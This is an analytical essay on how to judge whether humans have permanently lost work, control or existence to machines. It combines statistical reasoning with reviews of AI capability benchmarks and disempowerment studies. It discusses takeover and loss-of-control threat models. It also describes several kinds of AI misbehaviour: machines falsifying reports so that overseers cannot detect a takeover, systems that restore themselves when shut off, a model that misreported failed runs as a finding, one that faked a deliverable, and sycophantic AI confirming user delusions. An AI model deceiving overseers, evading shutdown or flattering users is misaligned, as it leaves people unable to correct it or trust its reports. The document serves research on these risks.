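Anyone who says that machines have permanently replaced humans in some role is making three claims: that humans have lost the role, that they have no way to regain it now, and that no way will open up later. The first two can be true when the third is false, as happened in Poland. By 1870 the Poles had been without a state for 75 years, and Russia had crushed their uprisings of 1830 and 1863. An observer could reasonably have said that Poland had lost its independence and had no way to regain it, but it became independent again in 1918.

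Writers on loss of control do not always distinguish losing control from losing it permanently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that they differ on whether people could get control back. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, limits the term to AI that operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Even then, the loss might not be permanent, since a path could open later. Two regulators using these different definitions might therefore agree on every fact but disagree on whether humanity had lost control.

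Stix and colleagues also plot twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop), using economic impact as a proxy for both. This makes sense for an accident that does damage until somebody contains it. It would fail if people lived comfortably under machines they could not remove, because that could last forever with almost no economic loss. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scale because it is so uncertain.

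Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a long wait does not prove a loss permanent, and that proof would require explaining why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. An observer who knows only that people had not regained control by 2150 should report only that. Suppose two countries have each gone fifty years without a human surgeon. In one, the medical schools still stand and anyone may reopen them. In the other, machines run every hospital and let no student in. The two countries could have identical surgery statistics, so an observer would need to know why there were no human surgeons to tell which loss was harder to reverse.

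### Why waiting proves little

Doctors face a simpler version of this problem when they ask whether a drug is safe. If 300 patients take it and none has a serious reaction, the drug might be harmless, or serious reactions might be too rare to show up in 300 people. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in n trials, where n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. For the 300 patients, that is 1 per cent.

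The rule applies to years as well as patients. If p, the yearly chance of reversal, were about 3 per cent, a century without a reversal would have a 5 per cent chance of happening. Higher values of p would make such a century even less likely, so an observer who sees one can provisionally rule them out. Every lower value remains possible.

| Years without a reversal | Yearly chances this rules out | Time to an even chance of reversal, at the highest value left |
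|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 23 years |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 230 years |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| 4.3 million | Above 0.00007% | 1 million years |

However long people wait without seeing a reversal, the rule of three still allows an even chance of one within about a quarter of the time already waited. By 1917, Poland had been under foreign control for 122 years. The rule would have put its yearly chance of independence at no more than 2.5 per cent, and it became independent the next year. Waiting long enough to support the million-year figure in the bottom row would take about fourteen times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

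Another way to estimate how long replacement will last comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every value of p, the yearly chance of a reversal, is equally likely. After T years without a reversal, they should put the chance of another n years without one at (T + 1) / (T + n + 1). After a century, that gives about an even chance of a second century and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of another million years.

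Both calculations assume that the chance of reversal is the same every year. A regime that was becoming more secure would be more durable than we would estimate from how long it had lasted, and one that was weakening unnoticed would be less durable. We cannot tell which is happening just by waiting to see whether the regime survives.

Under the medical guide, it also matters how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients took part for how long. A century in which nobody tried to take back control is like a drug trial without patients. People might have been content or frightened, or have forgotten that they could try, so the century would be little evidence of whether an attempt would have worked. Observers should therefore count attempts as well as years. If 300 serious and varied attempts had failed, the rule would give an upper limit of 1 per cent for the chance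 that a similar attempt succeeds.

### How much a sign can tell

An observation is strong evidence for a claim if it is likely when the claim is true and unlikely when the claim is false. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the observation should change the claim's probability. The following example uses invented numbers only to show how the reasoning works.

A collapse in the labour share could be weak evidence that humanity has permanently lost control, because it could also happen where people own and govern the machines. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that control is permanently lost, and that the labour share would collapse in 90 per cent of worlds where it is lost and 80 per cent of the others. Among 2,000 possible worlds that look the same to the observer so far, control is permanently lost in 100. The labour share would collapse in 90 of those and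 in 1,520 of the other 1,900. Seeing a collapse would therefore raise the observer's estimate only to 90 in 1,610, or 5.6 per cent.

Suppose instead that a government lawfully orders machines withdrawn from some important role, such as running the power grid, and they are not withdrawn. If this has a probability of 0.9 in worlds where control is permanently lost and 0.05 in the others, the observer would see it in 90 of the 100 worlds in the first group and 95 of the 1,900 in the second. The estimated probability of permanent loss rises from 5 per cent to 49 per cent.

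| Observation | Probability if control is permanently lost | Probability if not | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labour share collapses | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| Machines stay after a lawful order to withdraw them | 0.9 | 0.05 | 49% |
| Machines go after a lawful order to withdraw them | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.6% |

The result for the failed order depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that an order fails when control has not been permanently lost. That figure may be too low, because orders often fail for ordinary reasons. In December 2018 the British health secretary told the National Health Service to stop using fax machines by April 2020, and some hospitals still had them after the deadline, though people had not lost control of the machines. If orders to withdraw machines failed 30 per cent of the time when control had not been permanently lost, a failure would raise the estimated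 probability of permanent loss only to 14 per cent.

The example also doesn't distinguish losing control from losing it for good. The 1,900 worlds where control is not permanently lost include some where people are still in control and some where they have lost control but could regain it. Suppose there are 1,700 of the first kind, with the order failing in 15, and 200 of the second, with the order failing in 80.

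| | Worlds | Worlds where the order fails | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in control | 1,700 | 15 | 8% |
| Control lost but recoverable | 200 | 80 | 43% |
| Control permanently lost | 100 | 90 | 49% |

After the order fails, the observer can be 92 per cent sure that humans have lost control, but is almost as unsure as before whether they could regain it. If the order would fail just as often when the loss is temporary as when it is permanent, it would fail in 180 of the 200 worlds where recovery is possible. Permanent loss would remain half as likely as recoverable loss, so the failure would be no evidence that the loss is permanent. To distinguish the two, the observer needs to know why the order failed and what else people could try.

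A second failed order would be weaker evidence than the first, since both could have the same cause. Treating the failures as independent would raise the estimate from 49 to 94 per cent, but a government that issued the same badly drafted order twice would learn almost nothing from the second failure. It would learn more if it found out what went wrong and fixed it before issuing the second order.

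### Why an attempt fails

An order to remove machines could fail because nobody can do the work without them, or because people or the machines obstruct it. For example, a health ministry might order hospitals to stop using AI to decide which patients doctors see first. If the hospitals have no staff trained to do this, they may keep the machines. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general case, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority, and even physical access to the off switch, but cannot use them because it has no workable alternative. The ministry could train staff for five years and give the order again. If the hospitals then complied, that would show the loss of control had been recoverable.

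If a company that sells the machines went to court and won, humans would still be deciding the matter, though perhaps not the people voters wanted to decide it. It would be a much worse sign if engineers switched off the system, with trained staff ready and the courts' approval, and found that copies in other countries were still sending instructions to the hospitals. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping a component may not stop the process it belongs to. The engineers would then have to find out whether they had overlooked an ordinary connection, which they could cut, or whether the system restored itself whenever they cut one.

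Showing that replacement is permanent would require ruling out every way back: relearning skills, rebuilding institutions, using force, exploiting conflicts among the machines, and persuading the machines to step aside. Even if there were five independent routes and each had only a 10 per cent chance of working, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one did. No number of failed attempts could prove permanence conclusively, though a single lasting success would disprove it.

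Observers can also check whether the means of recovery exist before anyone tries to use them. Chin and colleagues argue that people can recover from a loss of control that AI causes only if systems to absorb failures, reset and rebuild exist at every level at which people pursue goals. For a water supply, this might mean valves that a person can turn by hand, a town with staff who know where the valves are, and a country that still makes the spare parts. Checking could take anywhere from an afternoon to a year, depending on the level. Finding these means would be good evidence that people could get the water supply back. Their absence would be weaker evidence that the loss is permanent, because people could build new ones if the machines let them.

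The more realistic a drill is, the more its success proves. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) ask three questions about experiments on AI behaviour that apply equally well to drills: whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, whether it covers the whole of it, and whether the result would hold outside the test. Switching off an office chatbot one Sunday, for example, would fail on all three as a test of whether a government is in control. A better drill would remove machines from something important, without telling them in advance, for long enough that stored supplies ran out.

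None of the 19 experiments that Uuk and colleagues assessed did well on whether its results would hold outside the test. They think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous behaviour, because no responsible researcher would create the real conditions. Drills have the same limit. It would be wrong to cut every hospital off from its machines to measure the deaths that followed, so the most realistic evidence would come from small tests and real emergencies.

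These methods can show that the known routes to recovery are closed, but they are much weaker evidence that no new route will appear. Strong evidence that the machines copy their goals without error, watch people closely enough to stop a revolt, and have no rivals would explain why recovery would stay unlikely. But an observer who studied the Russian army in 1870 would not have learned that a world war would free Poland. Claims about the distant future will always include a guess about routes that nobody has thought of.

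### What to look for in each role

The evidence that replacement is permanent differs for economic displacement, loss of control and extinction. People can reverse economic displacement for as long as they can restrict the machines, so evidence that it is permanent has to include evidence that they can no longer restrict them.

| Role | Strong evidence of permanent loss | Weak evidence | Evidence against | What could mislead |
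|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | People try to restrict machines and cannot enforce it, or years of training and investment fail to restore essential skills | A collapse in the labour share, or mass unemployment | A region runs its essential services without AI for months, or firms rehire people when machines become expensive | Jobs that exist only by law or custom make people look necessary |
| Control | Varied attempts to withdraw machines from important roles fail after people have fixed each earlier cause of failure, and the machines can resist new ones | AI drafts most laws, officials nearly always follow its advice, or many people feel powerless | People remove machines from an important role against the machines' advice, and the machines stay out | Elections continue, and machines obey orders they have no reason to resist |
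| Existence | A reliable search finds no living humans and no usable human cells or genomes | A falling population, or silence from remote communities | One community raises enough children to replace itself, or machines keep genomes and the means to raise children | Survivors hide, or machines imitate human voices and messages |

Evidence against permanent replacement is easier to get than strong evidence for it. If a region ran its own power, water and food supply without AI for a year, that would show that the people there could still do it. A failed attempt would not show that they had lost the ability for good, because they might succeed under other conditions, such as a drill that didn't begin in winter.

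Economic statistics are weak evidence about control partly because they might change only after control was lost. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that humanity could pass a point of no return years before AI made the world economy grow noticeably faster. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to be cheaper than the workers it replaced, and firms would need time to build factories. A single very capable system costing a million dollars a day could become the power behind a political faction much sooner. He suggests that misaligned AI might not even need to govern if it could persuade the authorities to ignore the few people warning about it. He also accepts that growth could instead speed up years before the point of no return.

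He cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not really pick up until around 1850. An economist in 1700 who looked for the transfer of power in world output figures would have missed it.

The precedent is good evidence that people can lose control long before the loss shows up in economic data, but poor evidence that the loss is permanent. Kokotajlo thinks a point of no return had probably passed by 1700, yet the Philippines and Indonesia regained their independence in the 1940s. But in much of the Americas, disease, war and settlement had reduced the Indigenous population so far that the descendants of Europeans and Africans came to outnumber it. An observer in 1700 would have had trouble telling from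 foreign rule alone which conquests would last. The size of the surviving population would have been a better guide, since it directly affects whether people can recover.

### Observers who depend on machines

In a world that machines ran, machines would probably produce most of the statistics, news and inspection reports that carry this evidence. Suppose the government orders machines out of the power grid and its screens then show that they have gone. If machines that had taken control would send exactly the same report as machines that had obeyed, the report is equally probable either way, so by Bayes' rule the observer's estimate stays at 5 per cent, however many such reports arrive.

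People can get round this by checking facts in ways the machines cannot easily alter. An engineer could go to the control room, read an old-fashioned meter, or see whether the lights stay on after someone cuts the cable. For large numbers of records, inspectors could use the rule of three. If they checked 300 random records by hand and found none false, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the records were false. They would have to choose the records and find the originals without help from the machines. Even then, a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss the deception if the machines had falsified only the one record that mattered.

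Sienicki and Sienicki add more ordinary reasons why people might miss what was happening. Machines might make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to inspect, and some behaviour might appear only under conditions that testers had not tried. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe scenarios people may be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it. A long list of minor incidents and no major ones should therefore not reassure people much, because the list would look the same if major incidents had happened undetected.

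A machine's admission that people had lost control would be stronger evidence than its denial, because machines would rarely have a reason to admit to power they wanted to keep or to claim power they lacked. An honest machine might answer truthfully if asked. People would still have to rule out that the admission was a malfunction, a joke or an attempt to frighten them into giving up.

Observers could also stop knowing what to look for. People who had grown up with machines deciding where cities went and which diseases got research money might no more think of changing those things than people now think of changing the weather, so there would be no failed attempts to notice. Written history would help if they had copies that the machines had not edited. In Greaves's case of secret lock-in, the decisive evidence exists but the public never sees it.

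### Extinction, which no human can confirm

No human could observe that humanity was extinct. Even the last survivor could not know that nobody else was alive. Machine successors or visitors from space could search for survivors, but people alive now would not learn the result.

For the same reason, humanity's record of survival is less informative than it looks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years without dying out, so the rule of three gives a yearly chance of extinction below 1 in 100,000. But people can only do this calculation if humanity has survived, even if its survival was unlikely. Nearly all of that time also passed without machines that could threaten anyone.

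People could see extinction coming, however. If no woman anywhere could have children any more, the youngest people might live for another eighty years with good reason to think they were the last. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this would not yet be extinction, because whether extinction followed would depend on biology and on what technology remained. For example, the last male northern white rhinoceros died in 2018, leaving two females, neither of which could carry a calf. Researchers have since made embryos from one female's eggs and frozen sperm, and hope to have a related subspecies carry them. A human population in the same position might also have laboratories, if the machines let people use them.

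Nobody can run an experiment that ends in extinction, so Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring the steps before it. Researchers can estimate how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it after detecting it, and how often an essential service recovers from a disruption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people detect 90 per cent of cases in time, stop 80 per cent of those they detect, and recover within a year from 95 per cent of those they don't stop. They would stop 72 per cent of all cases, and 1.4 per cent would lead to a disruption lasting more than a year.

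Better detection or better fallback systems would lower that figure, so it would be useful to a government. But the figure would not be the probability of a permanent loss, because people might recover in the second year. The 95 per cent would also come from local disruptions, where help can arrive from somewhere that still works, and in a worldwide failure there might be no such place.

### The best evidence comes late

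In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI. The definition is useful for planning, but people may lose influence gradually, with no single day that historians could agree on. The date also depends on who is trying to reduce the risk. A small research group could run out of useful things to do while a government could still shut down every large data centre in its territory.

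David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In 1908, for example, governments could easily have changed how companies built cars and how people used them, but nobody could predict the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole cities depended on cars. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it on a large scale and build it into the economy.

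Collingridge's dilemma is worse for permanent replacement than it was for cars. Controlling cars late was expensive, but governments did eventually require cleaner engines and fuel. The strongest evidence in the table would, by definition, come only after every attempt to regain control had failed.

Acting earlier means acting on weak signs, so people will often act unnecessarily. Suppose, in another invented example, that present arrangements will lead to a permanent loss of control in 100 of 2,000 possible worlds unless somebody changes them. If governments took precautions now in all 2,000 worlds, and the precautions worked half the time, they would prevent 50 losses. If governments instead waited for a sign as telling as the failed withdrawal order, they would see it in 185 worlds, 90 of them heading for permanent loss. If precautions worked only one time in twenty by then, they would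 prevent four or five losses.

Under either policy, governments would take precautions about 40 times for every loss they prevented. Waiting would therefore be no more efficient, and 95 of the 100 losses would still happen. This result depends on how quickly precautions stop working. If late precautions still worked one time in four, waiting would prevent 22 or 23 losses with far fewer unnecessary interventions, and a government with other urgent problems might reasonably prefer it. The dispute over whether people could respond to gradual disempowerment as it emerged is largely about how often late precautions would work.

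Uuk and colleagues judge the existing evidence similarly. They call the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which in their scheme rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. They conclude that weak evidence does not justify inaction, because the loss might be irreversible and the evidence could improve, but they also advise regulators not to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence. They add that loss of control may always look less well supported than dangers with simpler causes, so a regulator who demanded the same standard of proof for both would tend to neglect loss of control.

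People can take some precautions before settling the question. Stix and colleagues argue that, since people understand so little about which abilities and tendencies of AI systems could lead to loss of control, they should start with the things they can already decide, which are the setting a system works in, the tools it can reach and the actions it may take. An operator can deny a scheduling program access to the electricity controls without a theory of how it might misuse them. This is practical, but Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen that access over time.

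Collingridge's own answer to his dilemma was to keep decisions easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, preventing any one of them from becoming entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. For example, a power system of many small units leaves more choices open than one that depends on a few huge plants. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. For AI, his advice might mean using several suppliers, keeping some people in practice at every essential job, and holding regular drills in which a city runs its hospitals and water supply without AI.

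These drills would cost money and occasionally go wrong, and a country whose rivals didn't hold them might feel it was falling behind. They would also show whether an order to remove machines works, which is the most informative observation in the Bayesian example, while people still had time to train more staff and try again.

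## Do present measurements show that replacement has begun?

Governments and researchers publish plenty of data on how far AI has entered paid work, but much less on whether people are losing control. Nobody measures the danger of extinction directly. The data on work suggest that machines have taken over many tasks and perhaps some entry-level jobs, but the economy clearly still needs people.

### Pay, jobs and use

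The labour share for American businesses outside farming, as measured by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, averaged a little over 60 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century. It fell to about 56 per cent by the early 2010s and stood near 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Generative AI cannot have caused most of that fall, which came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists usually blame foreign competition, the growth of a few very profitable firms, and older kinds of automation. AI may be adding to the decline now, but the series does not separate the effects of different causes. A share of 54 per cent is also far from the near-zero share in Restrepo's model.

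Payroll records are more useful because they show who lost work and where. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from the American payroll company ADP. It compares occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same firms, so that one firm's bad year does not distort the result. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

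In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no effect and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Both findings could be right, because the Danish average mostly describes people who already had jobs, and a firm can cut its workforce without affecting them by hiring fewer beginners. Both studies end before the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they cover weaker tools than firms have now.

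A shortage of beginners would make replacement harder to reverse than its size suggests, because people who never get a first job writing software in 2025 will not be the experienced engineers who check the machines' software in the 2040s.

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026, and among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 per cent. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. These figures measure how many firms and employees use AI, not how many workers it has replaced. A firm counts as a user whether it has replaced a department or has one clerk who drafts emails with a chatbot, and Gallup's figures cover only people who have jobs.

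### What the machines can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the most quoted measure of AI's ability to do long tasks. It gives the same tasks to models and skilled people, then estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the people who attempted them.

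Such estimates can be very imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. METR has since added longer tasks, which should make its estimates more precise.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks left out much of what makes work hard. A computer could score every answer, nobody had to coordinate with anyone else, resources were seldom scarce, and mistakes had minor consequences. METR had listed these differences itself, and its November update added tasks that call for judgement. Models did badly on them. METR's staff judged none of the new tests that models designed for AI systems useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's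 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Companies' figures on their own work are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The 46 per cent rate suggests a time horizon of about three hours inside OpenAI, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Success also varied widely by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is right that 27 hours is a poor guide to everyday work, but success rates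 that at least double in seven months are still fast progress.

The Remote Labor Index instead tests AI on 240 freelance projects that clients have paid for, including ring designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched, the best AI met that standard on six projects, or 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result has since risen to 38 projects, or 15.8 per cent, by Claude Fable 5. Models were no worse at projects that had taken professionals longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. METR's figure therefore does not mean that AI can do any job up to 27 hours long.

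A job's skill level does not reliably predict how well AI does its tasks either. In an MIT study reported by Fortune (2026), AI did worse on average in legal and IT jobs than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance workers. But writing a builder's quotation does not replace the physical work of building.

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. In October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a first round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that staff graded each piece of work as they would a colleague's, with 100 per cent meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models averaged 65 per cent. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for the models in its experiment too low,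 so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in November, 82 per cent. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

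| Measurement | Work tested | Who judges | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software tasks with checkable answers | Mostly automatic checks | Half of tasks that take people up to 27 hours |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Its researchers' own tasks | Internal estimates | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks |
| Remote Labor Index, 2026 | 240 paid freelance projects | Human evaluators | 15.8% of projects |
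| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Its staff's regular work | Staff, by hand | 82% of the standard, with no task fully met |

A model that scores 82 per cent may displace nobody, because somebody still has to find and fix the other 18 per cent. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If models are close to doing many other tasks acceptably, employment could look stable for years and then change quickly, so stable employment today is weaker evidence against future displacement than it seems.

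These tests also bear on whether people could rely on machines to measure AI progress. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models. On a newer model, GPT-5.5, the AI judge accepted 17.9 per cent of projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent. In one of the failures, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering the 3D model the client wanted. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this.

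### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

There is much less evidence about control, and most of it concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

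Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message the AI wrote.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
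| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The first rate comes to about 1,100 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In the most common severe pattern, a user looked for confirmation of a belief, the AI emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on it.

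Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend among users in general, because users who leave ratings are not typical and the kind of person who does so may have changed. It is more worrying that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to others, which gives some support to Davidson's scenario of customers who prefer flattering AI. A model that Anthropic uses to imitate human preferences in training neither encouraged nor discouraged the pattern much.

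One Claude model screened the conversations and another graded them on a four-step scale from none to severe. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the grades fell within one step of a human's. That standard is loose, since a grader that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people had not rated severe. The study also covers only one company's assistant and analyses each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a person hands over a little more to the assistant each month.

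Even perfectly accurate grades would be weak evidence about whether humanity is losing control. Someone who lets a chatbot make their romantic decisions can still vote, and the company can still change the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also do not count lost skills as disempowerment unless people need them to see accurately or act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is sailors forgetting how to steer by the stars once they have GPS. That is sensible while GPS works, but such losses matter most to whether replacement would be permanent, because people would need the forgotten skills to take navigation back.

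The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Outsiders also depend on AI companies for much of the evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so readers cannot check the figure that would best show how fast people are handing AI research over to AI.

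### When people took AI away

Recent school bans are direct evidence that people can withdraw AI from some uses. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, in Education Week, reports that the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Withdrawing AI should have been easy here, because the schools still had their teachers, books and old lesson plans, and nobody fought the bans to protect the AI systems. The bans don't show whether an institution could recover work after its skilled staff had gone, and pupils can still use AI at home.

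In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release, because somebody had found a way around the model's safeguards, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic complied, which is good evidence that a government could still overrule a leading AI company. But hardly anyone could have depended on Fable after three days, and its users could switch to other models. Later versions are now on sale.

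After introducing an AI voice system, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer-service jobs, but it reversed that decision in August 2025. The reversal meant returning work to people, which neither the school bans nor the removal of Fable required on any scale. It was easy because the staff were still there and knew the job. Two years later, the bank might have had to hire and train new staff.

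In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. But the use of software that bypasses internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of them probably recovered because they had regained access to ChatGPT.

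### Extinction

The only current measurements relevant to whether machines will cause human extinction are those of what machines can do and whether people can control them. The world's population is still growing. Births are falling in many countries, but for reasons that long predate AI.

The capability figures leave out physical maintenance, one of the abilities that matter most. Vermeer's team at RAND argued that an AI intent on killing everyone would need to keep running without human maintainers. The Remote Labor Index, METR's tasks and Epoch's tests all consist of work on a computer, so a model could complete them all and still be unable to replace a failed electrical transformer. A useful test would measure how much of the upkeep of a power station or chip factory robots can do with nobody on site, and for how long.

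### The cost of taking a function back

Nobody regularly measures how long people would take to resume work that machines have taken over, or how much that would cost. OpenAI has come close by asking its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. This suggests that losing the agents would set the researchers back a great deal, but it does not show whether they would return to their old speed in a week or a year. People are also often poor judges of how they would cope.

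METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1 per cent gain in speed, including the many ideas that failed. The six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300. Researchers could adapt this method to work that machines already do by estimating how much people would have to spend to match the machines' quality.

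They would also have to measure time, because money cannot buy experienced staff who do not exist. Suppose a tax office needs 200 trained people to work without AI, and each trained person can train two newcomers a year, who can then train others. The number of trained people triples every year, so if n of them are left, recovery takes

T = log(200 / n) / log 3

years.

| Trained people left | Years to reach 200 |
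|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 0 | The formula gives no answer |

In this invented example, cutting the trained staff from 20 to 2 adds only about two years. Losing the last two is much worse, because newcomers would have to learn from records or from the machines. An office could therefore lose nearly all its experts with little visible loss of resilience, then lose most of its remaining resilience when the last two retired. A cheap yearly count of the people who could still do each essential job unaided would reveal this risk, which the labour share cannot.

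Counting those people would not show whether they could do the work. To find out, an agency could pick a few offices at random, withdraw the AI for a month while keeping it on standby, and record errors, delays, overtime and how long staff took to get back to an agreed standard. Random choice matters because offices that volunteered would probably be the ones best able to cope. Unplanned failures could supply more data. After criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals went back to pen and paper, and the service needed about four months to restore its systems. After every such failure, investigators could record which jobs people managed by hand and which stopped.
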